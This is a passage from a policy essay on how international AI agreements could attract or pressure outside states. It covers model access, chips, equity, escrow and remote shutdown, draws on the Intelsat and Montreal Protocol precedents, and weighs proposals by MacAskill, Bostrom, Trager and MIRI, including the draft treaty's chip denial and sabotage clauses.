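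States that join early need some protection against hold-outs getting better terms later. The United Arab Emirates obtained this in its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States. It gave up enriching uranium and extracting plutonium, but if Washington offered better terms to another Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons, the UAE could ask for the same. Under such a clause, founders may have to extend any later concession to early members too, which makes their refusal to reward delay easier to believe. It may also prevent them from reaching a deal with a state they really need.

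Strict terms can be hard to extend to other states even after one state accepts them. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* describes how the United States secured a promise from Taiwan, like the one from the Emirates, not to make nuclear fuel. The State Department official Rose Gottemoeller then said that she did not like calling this promise the "Gold Standard" because of what the label implied about America's other nuclear agreements. Countries with large civil programmes, such as Japan and South Korea, had much more to lose by giving up fuel-making than the Emirates did. An offer of technology is more likely to secure restraint before a state has built the industry it would have to give up.

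## What an AI agreement can offer states outside it

Much of what the parties to an AI agreement could offer outsiders would run on the parties' own computers. The parties could therefore cut off an uncooperative state far more easily than a supplier could disable a finished nuclear reactor. But they could also cut off a state that had kept its commitments, as American allies learned in June 2026.

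### Comparing the goods

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) divides the possible offers into resources for building AI (such as computing power and data), access to finished systems, and a share of the money AI earns. The parties could also share what they know about safety, or promise not to use AI against a cooperating country.

An offer gives an outsider a reason to cooperate only if it is an *excludable benefit*, one that the parties can withhold from those who do not cooperate. Once the outsider accepts, it has to trust the parties if they can withdraw the benefit, and they have to trust the outsider if the benefit helps it build frontier models.

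| Good | Can the parties withhold it? | Can they withdraw it after delivery? | Does it help the recipient become a rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a model over the internet | Yes, but this means little if a free model is nearly as good | Yes, almost at once | Somewhat, because the recipient can train its own model on the answers |
| A copy of the model | Yes, until somebody leaks or publishes it | No | Yes, because the recipient can study and modify it |
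| Rented computing power | Yes | Yes, almost at once | Yes, unless the owner checks what the recipient trains |
| Chips on the recipient's territory | Yes, while few companies can make them | Only by stopping replacements and support | Yes, strongly |
| Safety knowledge | Partly, because researchers publish much of it | No | A little for methods of testing models, more for methods of training them |
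| Money | Yes | Only future payments | Indirectly, by freeing its own budget for AI |
| Equity in a joint project | Yes | Only by freezing or seizing the shares | Little, unless technical data comes with the shares |
| Assurances of sovereignty | Yes | Yes, perhaps just when they matter most | No, and they remove one motive for rivalry |

Most benefits that the parties to an agreement could not take back would also help the recipient compete with them. An outside state would feel safest with chips on its own soil and a copy of the model, but the parties would be least willing to give these to a near-rival. They would rather offer access to the model over the internet, because they can cut it off. Money and equity are a reasonable compromise, but a state that fears being left without AI may not accept them as a substitute.

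Even letting customers use a model over the internet carries some risk. A customer can ask a strong model many questions and train a weaker one on its answers, which is called *distillation*. American officials and companies accuse China of doing this on a large scale, which Beijing denies, according to Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*.

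Safety knowledge seems the easiest benefit to share, since the parties also gain when other laboratories have fewer accidents. Dennis and colleagues give the example of the United States sharing data on the positions of objects in space with other governments, including China's, to prevent satellite collisions. But *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that joint safety research can also advance a rival's capabilities, reveal sensitive information or create opportunities to do harm. Methods for checking compliance are probably the safest to share, because both sides need them for the agreement to work. That also makes them a poor reward, as the parties would be unlikely to withhold them from anyone willing to be checked.

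### How Intelsat shared a satellite network

The best precedent for shared ownership is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar recount its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

In the early 1960s the United States had the technology and the money to build the satellite network alone. It wanted partners because it was competing with the Soviet Union for the support of developing countries, and because other governments would have to build ground stations or let Americans build them. In 1962 Congress set up a private company, COMSAT, to create the system with other countries. European governments thought about threatening to build a rival network, realised they did not have the technology, and negotiated for the best terms they could get.

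In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed interim agreements on a shared satellite system. Members invested capital and paid to use the satellites. In exchange they received the service, a return on their investment and free access to the system's inventions and technical data. Their companies could also win contracts in proportion to their country's investment if their price and quality were competitive.

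Votes depended on expected use, which the members estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1 per cent, and a limit on new members' votes kept its share from ever falling below 50.5 per cent, so it could block any decision. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 per cent on top of the American votes, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. For some of these, such as budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if a dispute lasted 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 per cent, so if all three sided with the United States, the Europeans could delay such a decision but not stop it. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

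The United States got these terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them. The interim agreements obliged it to convene the talks and required that the final terms let every member contribute to policy. The talks began in February 1969, and the members agreed on a text in May 1971. Under the definitive agreements, which took effect in 1973, the United States could have no more than 40 per cent of the votes, however much it used the system. COMSAT also lost its role as the network's manager after a transition that lasted until 1979.

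The United States kept a promise that reduced its control over Intelsat, which is encouraging for anyone designing an AI project. By then it had achieved much of what it wanted, since Intelsat had reached global coverage in 1969, but it still needed other countries' ground stations and telephone traffic. A government that owned the world's most capable AI might need its partners much less by the time it had to renegotiate.

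The Soviet Union launched a competing system, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small. Intelsat's own members did more to weaken its position. Intelsat's interim agreements had ruled out regional systems, but the definitive ones included a procedure for setting them up. Domestic satellites began competing with Intelsat in the 1970s, regional systems such as Europe's Eutelsat followed in the 1980s, and fibre-optic cables took much of its telephone business in the 1990s. Governments privatised Intelsat in 2001.

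For satellites, this competition mostly meant lower prices. In an AI project, former partners could use what they had learned inside to build their own frontier models. An AI version would therefore need a much firmer ban on separate projects than Intelsat had, and a way to enforce it against both members and outsiders.

### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill proposed such a version in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. He calls the note a work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

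The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus four countries essential to making chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other governments and very large companies could buy in later. China would be welcome to join later, and MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that more likely.

| Group | Share of equity | What it would receive |
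|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Profits, a majority of votes, half of the project's computing power on its territory, the right to buy frontier chips |
| Eight other founders | 15% together | Profits, votes, the right to buy frontier chips, a means of shutting down the data centres |
| Later members | Up to 23% together | Profits and, for governments only, votes and the right to buy frontier chips |
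| Countries in good standing | 10% together | Profits, cheap but restricted use of models, trade in AI products, promises about sovereignty and newly valuable resources |
| All other countries | None | No AI-related trade with members |

Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations without the project's approval. The project would hire one or more existing companies to build its models. A country outside the project would be in good standing if it could show that it had not trained a model above the same threshold without permission and had not attacked a member, including by cyberattack. On sovereignty, the project would promise not to use AI to violate a country's independence or to persecute people in its territory.

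The United States could decide most questions alone. But major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or whether a country was in good standing, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founders, so any four founders could block them.

The shares offered to non-members are small. Half of the reserved 10 per cent would be divided equally among countries and half by population. If 180 countries qualified and the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year, Kenya, with about 0.7 per cent of the world's people, would receive about $600 million a year, or roughly 0.5 per cent of its economy. China, with about 17 per cent of the world's people, would receive around $9 billion, or 0.05 per cent of its economy. The money might well appeal to Kenya, which has no frontier laboratory to give up, but it would hardly affect China's decision about whether to stop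 frontier training.

China's main alternative would be to give up its own frontier training in return for the right to buy shares in a project with an American majority. MacAskill accepts that a coalition of democracies is less likely to include China than a project run by the United Nations, and that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict. He replies that a UN project is less feasible and could stall in the Security Council. This is a fair argument for preferring his plan, but it doesn't solve the problem of excluding a near-rival.

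Another objection is that the project might speed up the development it is meant to make safer, because it would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise carry out. MacAskill would accept reaching AGI earlier in exchange for a lead large enough to let the developer slow down at dangerous moments. That trade makes sense only if the project actually gains such a lead and its managers use it to proceed cautiously.

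He also worries about bureaucracy and giving so much power to one organisation. His safeguards are aimed mainly at the United States. The founders' leaders would all have access to switches that could shut down the data centres, and the project would encrypt each model and split it among them, so that nobody could use it unless two-thirds agreed. He proposes splitting the models only if it is technically possible. A model normally has to be decrypted to run, so a government that controlled the data centre might be able to copy it while it was running.

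### Amodei's coalition and Bostrom's shareholders

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies share the benefits of powerful AI with countries that supported its strategy. The coalition would secure its own supply of chips, develop powerful AI quickly and use it to gain military superiority, while keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. Amodei argued that as more countries joined, these adversaries would eventually do better by giving up the competition and taking the same deal.

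For countries without a frontier laboratory, this is a conditional offer of access much like MacAskill's. It is riskier with near-rivals, because they would see the coalition's military lead growing before they received anything, and so would have a strong reason to race while they still can. The reply is that racing will look less attractive as the coalition grows and controls more of the chip supply. That might be right if the coalition had a long lead. But China is close enough to believe that it can catch up, so it could face the threat years before it finds the offer persuasive.

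In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes letting outsiders buy shares in the companies that build AGI. Investors around the world already own parts of many AI and chip companies, which he regards as an imperfect version of the same idea. Governments could go further by encouraging foreign investors to buy shares, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country, and by promising not to nationalise the company or force foreigners to sell.

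Shares could carry different numbers of votes. Bostrom's illustration has three classes, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If a company issued 99 million shares of the first class and one million of the third, holders of the first class would receive 99 per cent of the profits but only 9 per cent of the votes. The company could sell foreign investors a large stake in its success without giving them control, and could limit the shares with more votes to citizens of countries that had accepted common safety rules.

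Bostrom's plan can begin without a treaty and needs little public money. It also gives influential people in many countries a reason to oppose a seizure of the company. He compares it with a project owned by the American government, which would exclude about 96 per cent of the world's population from ownership. Under Bostrom's plan, poor countries would still own very little unless charities or public funds bought shares for them. Taxes on the profits would go mainly to the company's home country, which is one reason other governments might prefer an arrangement like Intelsat.

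The more serious objection is that owning shares does not guarantee use of the technology. The host government could still ban exports of the best models for security reasons, leaving a foreign shareholder with profits from a system that its own country could not use. Bostrom accepts that shareholding would not be enough to make rivals abandon their own programmes. He thinks it might make those programmes somewhat less urgent, and might persuade rivals to step back if everyone came to see the race as extremely dangerous. In that case, rivals would step back mainly to avoid the danger, and the shares would make restraint easier to accept.

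### Sharing benefits without a joint project

Dennis and colleagues set out options that don't require creating a joint owner. Governments and companies could subsidise computing power, reduce the price of using models, or pay part of AI profits into an international fund. They could also make any of these benefits conditional on the recipient following safety rules.

Ordinary trade might spread many of the benefits that an agreement offers, which would make the offer worth little. If trade would not spread them, powerful states may be unwilling to share, or may use the benefits to force weaker countries into other concessions. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found that sharing can also make a race worse by narrowing the gap between competitors. Dennis and colleagues reply that governments should begin with low-risk options, such as digital infrastructure and AI applications for health or farming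 in poorer countries, and add monitoring to more ambitious offers.

Starting with low-risk help is sensible for development, but it does little to stop frontier training, because the countries that most need digital infrastructure can rarely train a frontier model. It could matter more in countries that might host data centers for others, because a government that gets good electricity and data connections for local use has less reason to accept a tenant who wants to avoid a cap.

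All the proposals depend on recipients believing that the benefits will continue. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that plans around a promised benefit and then loses it may be worse off than if it had never received the offer.

### The June 2026 cut-off

In 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries access to Mythos, its most advanced model. Less than two weeks later, in June, the US government told the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. The government also appears to have pressed OpenAI to limit access to its newest model. It later lifted the restrictions on both companies. This account comes from *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy 2026), by Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research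 institute.

The order had a wider effect than its wording required. The Atlantic Council's *The new non-alignment* (2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models worldwide, citing the risk that foreign nationals would use them. Americans therefore lost access too.

Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, wrote that Washington was worried about cybersecurity at home and chose export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice. In his view, it did not seriously consider the effect on its allies, so it does not seem to have been punishing them. An outsider can try to avoid punishment by behaving well, but it can do little to avoid harm from a decision made without considering it.

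The fifteen countries had only a company's offer, so the episode is weaker evidence of how Washington would treat a formal treaty with them. The quick reversal also counts in Washington's favour. But the cut-off showed that the government could override the company immediately, and access under any treaty would depend on the same government's willingness not to interfere.

Dependence on the model makes the potential loss from being cut off greater than the simple participation condition implies. In the earlier illustration, access worth 5 and confidence of 0.8 contributed 4 to the outsider's side of the calculation. Suppose the outsider has reorganised its hospitals and tax offices around the model and would lose 3 if the parties cut it off. The offer is then worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 3 = 3.4. If confidence falls to 0.5, it is worth only 1. A cautious government would use the model for less important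 work, reducing both the possible loss and the benefit.

Satellite companies withheld services that other countries relied on before AI companies did. In 2022, Ukrainian sea drones heading for Russian warships in Crimea lost their connection because Elon Musk, whose company runs the Starlink satellites, had decided not to activate the service there. During the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, the imaging company Planet Labs withheld pictures of the conflict zone at the White House's request. In *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, Gupta (2026) uses both cases to argue that armed forces are adopting foreign AI without enough protection against losing access to it.

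### When access is worth having

Winter-Levy and his colleagues argue that a middle power's strategy should depend on how fast frontier AI improves and how far the best systems are ahead of open or cheap alternatives, a gap they call the *frontier premium*. An open model is one that anyone can download and run, so its maker cannot easily take it back.

| | Large frontier premium | Small frontier premium |
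|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | Chokepoint World | Transform or Die |
| Slower progress | Tiered Access | Adopt for Advantage |

In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group builds systems that others cannot easily copy. Laboratories learn to prevent distillation, American export controls keep the best chips scarce, and the gap between American and Chinese systems widens quickly. Access to these systems would then be worth a great deal to outsiders, so the parties to an agreement would have the most to offer. But access would also be at its least reliable, because security agencies would want to restrict models with powerful military and cyber capabilities.

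This reverses when the best model is worth only slightly more than the best free one. Suppose the best model is worth 8 to a country and the best free model 3, so access adds 5. If free models improve until they are worth 7, access adds only 1. With confidence at 0.8 and everything else in the earlier illustration unchanged, the outsider's side of the comparison falls from 10 to 6.8, against a gain of 10 from going alone. Better free models may reduce that gain too, since a state that can download a nearly equal model has less reason to spend heavily on building its own.

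The speed of AI progress still matters when the best models are only slightly better than free ones. If free models are good and improving fast, a country gains most by reorganising its economy quickly, and help with data centres, training and electricity may be worth more to it than access to a slightly better model. If progress is slower, the country has time to adapt and compare suppliers.

The Tony Blair Institute expects most of AI's value to come from using and adapting models rather than from building the largest ones. If so, access to frontier models would be a weak inducement. Chatham House, a British research institute, regards foreign open models as much safer to rely on than foreign proprietary ones. A country can keep using an open model it has downloaded, though it still depends on the developer to publish newer versions.

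Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes American leadership as a narrow and probably shrinking opportunity to influence how AI spreads. If so, the United States should offer access while it is still valuable. But if an agreement offered only access, states could lose their reason to cooperate once free models caught up, so the parties should also offer something that keeps its value, such as equity.

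Competition between suppliers can also reduce the value of access. The United States offers partners advanced chips and technology through Pax Silica, while China's World AI Cooperation Organisation offers cheaper, open systems. Kazakhstan's AI minister brought his country into the American initiative in June 2026 and, three weeks later in Shanghai, made it a founding member of the Chinese one. The US State Department has since warned that a country cannot be a trusted member of Pax Silica while taking a substantial part in a competing project.

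If Washington makes an exclusive offer, a country forced to choose might choose China. Verdier found that states joined the nuclear treaty more slowly when suppliers competed for sales, and competition could similarly delay states from joining an AI agreement. To protect a joint limit, the United States and China could keep competing for customers but agree that neither would supply a country that broke the limit.

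A group of outsiders might also try to do without either the United States or China. Reed cites Leicht's estimate that allied democracies could build their own frontier models for about $500 billion over four years. That would be around 0.6 per cent a year of the combined economic output of the six G7 members other than the United States. They could afford it, but their finance ministries would have to borrow for a project with no business case, under pressure from Washington and probably from their own voters. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* recommends that middle powers pool their efforts and look for cheaper approaches. By its figures they are far behind, with the United States and China hosting about 90 per cent of the world's supercomputing capacity.

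### Making a promise harder to revoke

The simplest protection is to put chips in the recipient's territory. The parties could not easily take them back, though they could stop supplying replacements and software. Kazakhstan, for example, has signed an investment deal worth up to $10 billion, involving Nvidia, to build what it calls a "data centre valley". But local chips would not have protected anyone in June 2026 because, as the Atlantic Council points out, a government with authority over the company that owns a model has authority over the model wherever it runs. Local chips mainly guarantee that a country can keep running open models.

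They also make the parties somewhat less secure. A recipient could use enough of them to train a model above the cap, so inspectors would need to see what it was running. Storing a copy of a frontier model there would give thieves another target. The buildings could also be attacked. Gupta notes that Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates during the 2026 war.

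Under escrow, a third party would hold the promised good and release it to the recipient if the parties broke their promise. This is easiest with money. The parties could deposit three years of payments in a neutral country, and the recipient would collect them if access stopped without good reason. A government that would gain 6 by cutting off access but lose a deposit worth 8 would do better to keep its promise. But the gain might exceed any deposit in a security emergency, and somebody would have to judge what counted as a good reason.

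Placing a copy of a model in escrow with a third party, who would hand it over if the recipient were cut off, would protect the recipient better but is much more dangerous. The copy could leak, and nobody could undo its release. It would also become outdated, so the parties would have to keep replacing it with newer and more powerful models. Escrow therefore makes sense only for models that the parties would be willing to see spread, such as those a year or two behind the frontier.

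Equity is harder to revoke because seizing the shares would damage the host country's reputation with other investors. It creates a security risk because shareholders can learn about the company and influence it. Bostrom notes that the American committee that reviews foreign investment can already restrict investors' votes and access to information. Such limits would protect secrets, but each one brings the outsider's stake closer to a simple claim on profits.

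Bostrom and MacAskill would both add remote shutdown. In one version, each of several countries regularly sends a coded message to the data centres, which stop working if too few messages arrive. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, it would take six countries withholding theirs to halt the centres. The threat of shutdown would make seizing the data centres less attractive. But shutdown cannot restore access for the countries that lost it, and a host determined to take over might remove the mechanism first. The mechanism also gives hackers a way to shut down systems that hospitals and armies may depend on.

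Mutual dependence could help protect a country's access to AI without new institutions. If the United States relied on a country's chipmaking equipment, minerals or data centres, cutting that country off from AI would invite retaliation. Winter-Levy and his colleagues consider this leverage valuable in almost every future, above all in the scenario called Chokepoint World. Chatham House warns that a junior partner may still have little room to act if the superpower's priorities change. In *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), the economist Cristina Caffarra goes further, arguing that tying European industry to American laboratories would only deepen Europe's dependence.

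Leicht still thinks that mutual dependence is the best hope for allies, although he doubts that it constrains the present American administration. These views are compatible because leverage works only on a government that considers the consequences, and the June order shows that a government may not. Leverage also carries a security risk. A supplier able to withhold chipmaking machines from the United States might also threaten to sell them to China, and carrying out that threat could help create the near-rival that the agreement was meant to prevent.

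As a more modest protection, the parties could agree to give recipients 30 days' notice before ending access, to exempt essential services such as hospitals and power grids, and to pay a fixed sum if an emergency forced them to act sooner. Recipients would have time to switch to an open model, and the parties would keep control of the technology. Officials would also have to list who would be affected before ending access.

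## Raising the cost of staying outside

Some outsiders gain more by going alone than the parties can offer them for cooperating. The parties can then try to increase the penalty for staying outside. In the earlier illustration of the participation condition, the outsider's side came to 10, including an expected penalty of 2. If its gain from going alone rose to 14, raising the expected penalty to 6 would keep it cooperating without a better offer.

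If a threat works, the parties avoid the losses they would suffer by carrying it out. But the outsider must believe that they would carry it out. Suppose cutting off trade would cost the parties 5, and the outsider's cooperation is worth 30 to them. If the cut-off has only a one in ten chance of changing the outsider's mind, their expected gain is 3, which is less than the cost, so they would probably do nothing. If the cut-off cost them only 1, they would go ahead.

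Trade penalties suit agreements that are already large. In the ten-country example, a member gains 31.5 by leaving the full coalition. If each of the other nine responded with a trade restriction that made it lose 3.5, it would lose exactly as much as it gained. Suppose each restriction also makes the country imposing it lose 2. Nine members facing one outsider would lose 2 each, which is tolerable. Three members facing seven outsiders would lose 14 each, more than the 11.5 each gets from the agreement, so a small group needs some other way to grow first.

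### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam, destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that protects life from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, industrial countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and governments later agreed to end it. A country outside the protocol would still have benefited from the recovering ozone layer, and its factories could have taken over the production that the parties gave up.

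The negotiators therefore restricted trade with non-parties. Parties had to stop buying CFCs from them in 1990 and stop selling to them in 1993. From 1993 they also had to refuse listed products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners, from non-parties. The parties considered banning goods made with CFCs but no longer containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with the chemicals, but decided this was not feasible because customs officers cannot tell how a board was cleaned.

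Two other rules made the ban easier to apply. The protocol could take effect only after at least eleven states accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, so no small group would have to impose the ban alone. The parties could also exempt a non-party that proved it was meeting the same limits.

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could delay their cuts by ten years. China and India still refused to join because they had done little to cause the damage and switching would mean paying for substitutes that Western companies were developing. In London in June 1990, the parties created the Multilateral Fund to cover developing countries' extra costs of switching. It began with $160 million for three years, and would grow to $240 million if China and India joined. Rich and developing countries each got seven of the fourteen seats on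 its executive committee, and spending decisions needed a majority in both groups.

China joined in June 1991 and India a year later, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined. China and India had won better terms by holding out, but the fund was also open to other developing countries, including Mexico, the first country to ratify. Opening the fund to them avoided the kind of grievance that India's separate nuclear deal later created in Pakistan.

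### What the trade ban and the money achieved

The effects of the trade ban and the fund are hard to separate, because both began in the early 1990s, just as substitutes were becoming cheaper. The best evidence comes from places where only one of them applied.

South Korea joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992 without money from its fund. Brack (1996), in *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol*, linked the decision to the danger of losing export markets. Taiwan could not join because most governments do not recognise it as a state, and it could not draw on the fund. It still followed the protocol's limits, largely to protect its exports. For these two economies, the trade ban seems to have been enough without financial help.

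Trade restrictions alone did not bring China and India into the Montreal Protocol. The restrictions were in the 1987 text, but both countries stayed out until the parties promised money. They had large home markets and less to lose from a ban on products containing CFCs, although the threat of restrictions may have made them more willing to join once the fund existed.

Scott Barrett, whose treaty models appeared earlier, argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the trade restrictions were essential to the protocol's success. They were credible partly because they helped the countries that imposed them. Without the ban, factories could have moved to non-parties and sold CFCs back to the parties. Blocking those sales protected the ozone layer and the parties' industries, even if the non-parties never joined.

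The protocol was also an unusually easy case. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion. Even if no other country acted, it estimated, the benefits would exceed $1 trillion, mainly from fewer cases of skin cancer. *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* (Murdoch and Sandler, 1997) found that the reductions countries made in the late 1980s were consistent with each pursuing its own interest. The penalty and the fund only had to bring in countries with a modest reason to stay out. A government that expects AI to decide its wealth or security would need much more persuasion.

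Joining also did not guarantee compliance. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China. By then China had been a party for more than 25 years and had received money to close its CFC factories.

### Nordhaus's climate club

The economist William Nordhaus asked how large a trade penalty it would take to stop countries from free-riding on climate policy. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), he modelled fifteen countries and regions that could join a club by adopting a minimum carbon price. Members would put the same percentage tariff on all goods from non-members. He chose a uniform tariff because one based on the carbon in each product would be complicated and too small to change many decisions.

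Without a tariff, no useful club survived. Nordhaus then tested tariffs of up to 10 per cent with four carbon prices.

| Carbon price per ton | Result |
|---|---|
| $12.50 or $25 | A tariff of a few per cent brought in all or nearly all regions |
| $50 | A tariff of 5 per cent or more produced most of the possible benefit |
| $100 | Even a tariff of 10 per cent could not sustain a large club |

Small tariffs are credible in the model because they can benefit the countries that impose them. A large importer's tariff pushes down the price foreign sellers receive, and its government collects the revenue. This benefit disappears if the countries facing the tariffs retaliate. Nordhaus proposed changing trade law to permit the club's tariffs and forbid retaliation, but those countries would have to accept the change and would have little reason to.

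The table is discouraging for a strict limit on AI, because a given tariff becomes less effective the more countries must give up to comply. A country that sells $200 billion of goods a year to the members would lose at most $10 billion a year from a 5 per cent tariff, since its exporters could keep their customers by cutting prices by about 5 per cent. A government without a frontier laboratory might comply to avoid that loss, but one that expected to build the world's most capable AI probably would not.

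### Certifying countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed making access to members' markets depend on how a country regulates AI. A new International AI Organization would examine each country's laws and regulators, and certify countries that met agreed minimum standards. Governments would remain responsible for regulating their own companies and models.

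The model is civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well governments oversee air safety but leaves grounding aircraft to national regulators. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country does not meet the international standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States.

The proposal has four main parts:

- Members ban imports of goods, wherever they were made, if any stage of production used AI from an uncertified country.
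- They can also stop exporting specialised chips and other AI inputs to it.
- After a transition period, a country has to enforce these bans to keep its own certificate.
- National regulators inspect the companies, and the organisation offers to do so for countries that lack the capacity.

The duty to enforce is the most original part of the proposal. A government usually prefers to let others bear the cost of a trade ban. Suppose enforcing the ban would cost a government 2, while losing its own certificate for failing to enforce it would cost 20. The government will enforce the ban even if it doesn't care about the uncertified country's behaviour. As Trager and colleagues point out, governments would have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules, which reverses the usual problem of getting them to enforce rules together.

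National inspection would let countries with frontier laboratories keep more of their secrets from foreign officials. Countries with little AI industry would give up little by joining and would get seats on the board. The founders could start with a small group if a global agreement took too long.

The scheme depends on somebody being willing to withdraw the certificate. If the United States failed the audit, every other member would have to give up American AI products and many other imports or lose its own certificate, so members would probably look for a reason to pass it. The threat is much more believable against a small country that rents data centres to a laboratory fleeing regulation.

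Tracing AI through supply chains would also be difficult. A car might contain parts designed with help from an uncertified country's model, and nothing in the finished car would show it. The ozone negotiators gave up on the same problem with circuit boards. A narrower ban on AI services, models and chips would be easier to enforce, but it would hurt the outsider less.

Trade law is less of an obstacle than it may seem. In 1998 the United States lost a case at the World Trade Organization over its ban on shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles, mainly because it had treated exporting countries unevenly. It revised the rules, kept the ban and won in 2001. A certification scheme would be more likely to survive a legal challenge if it applied the same test to everyone and gave countries time to meet it.

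Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 review by Hoffman and others as evidence that treaties with a trade component are more likely to work. That review found consistent success among treaties about trade and finance, which is different from using trade to enforce a safety rule. But it also identified enforcement as the one design choice likely to make other kinds of treaty more effective, which supports the proposal.

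The scheme's largest gap is its deliberate exclusion of military AI. It covers only civilian AI and leaves out systems built under direct state authority for the armed forces or intelligence services. Trager and colleagues expect military limits to take longer and think civilian rules could help prepare for them. Until such limits exist, a certified government could move its most dangerous project into a defence ministry and keep its access to everyone's markets.

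### The draft superintelligence agreement

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned of extinction from AI, would go much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out a complete draft treaty to stop the development of AI able to destroy humanity. The United States and China would lead it through an Executive Council that acts only when both agree. Parties would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, slightly less than DeepSeek used for one of its models in 2024, and restrict research that makes AI more capable.

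Several articles deal with countries that refuse to join or later leave.

| Article | Treatment of outsiders |
|---|---|
| I | Parties deny them AI chips and chipmaking capacity that could lead to superintelligence without supervision |
| VI | Parties normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the equipment to make them, and need authorisation to sell them other advanced chips |
| X | Parties may help each other look for dangerous AI work in their territory, but have no duty to |
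| XII | Parties may use sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military force to stop a prohibited project |
| XV | A party that leaves gives a year's notice, surrenders or disables its large chip clusters, and remains subject to Article XII |

Denying chips is the main everyday penalty for staying outside. Even the rule on other advanced chips covers anything made with 28-nanometre technology or better, including the processors in phones and laptops. Outsiders could still rent computing power inside member countries, where inspectors would check how they use it. Scher and colleagues suggest that parties could later cut off this rented computing power and outsiders' use of models over the internet.

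Members, by contrast, could buy AI chips with a presumption of approval. They would still need the Executive Council's consent to buy chipmaking equipment, because a country might join, build factories and then leave. For the same reason, Article XV would require a country to give up its hardware before leaving. When North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it kept what it had learned and built.

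The case for such severity rests on the belief that one superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. On these estimates, a treaty that one determined outsider refused to join would do little more than delay superintelligence.

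Like the ban on CFC imports, chip denial helps the parties even if the outsider never gives in, because every chip they withhold slows the project they fear. It is also fairly cheap for them, since few companies make the essential equipment and most customers would be inside the agreement. If China were a party, the threat of denial would be credible against almost any country still outside.

### Sabotage and military force

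Article XII is much harder to defend. It would let a single party act if there were credible evidence that a state was developing superintelligence or was about to start. Except in emergencies, the party would first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It could then sabotage the project through computer networks, seize chips or destroy a data centre. It would have to publish its reasons, avoid unnecessary harm to civilians and stop once the danger had passed.

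Scher and colleagues reply to critics that governments already carry out such attacks without written limits, citing the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Writing the threat down could strengthen deterrence and make abuse harder. They accept that these precedents show only that governments can carry out such attacks, not that the attacks work.

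Parties would promise not to retaliate against a justified attack, but the country attacked would have made no such promise. A strike on data centres in Russia, France or another nuclear power outside the agreement could start a nuclear war. This risk would make the threat least credible against some of the outsiders most able to build advanced AI. The threat would be more credible against a small state, though sanctions might well be enough there.

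Attacking a state's weapons programme can also make the state want the weapons more. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Braut-Hegghammer (2011) concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* that the raid led Saddam Hussein to commit to a secret and much better-funded weapons programme.

The legal argument is weak as well. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to a state that has suffered an armed attack. Some governments accept action against an imminent attack, but a training run in a foreign data centre would be hard to describe as one. The Security Council unanimously condemned the Osirak raid. A treaty between two governments also cannot remove a third country's rights.

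Governments would have the least evidence about states outside the agreement, where decisions about how to respond would be most serious. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably check from a distance how chips are being used, so members would have inspectors inside their data centres. An outsider would have none, and a foreign government might have to judge from satellite pictures and intercepted messages whether a data centre there was being used to train a prohibited model or run an old one. Such judgments can be wrong, as when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that did not exist.

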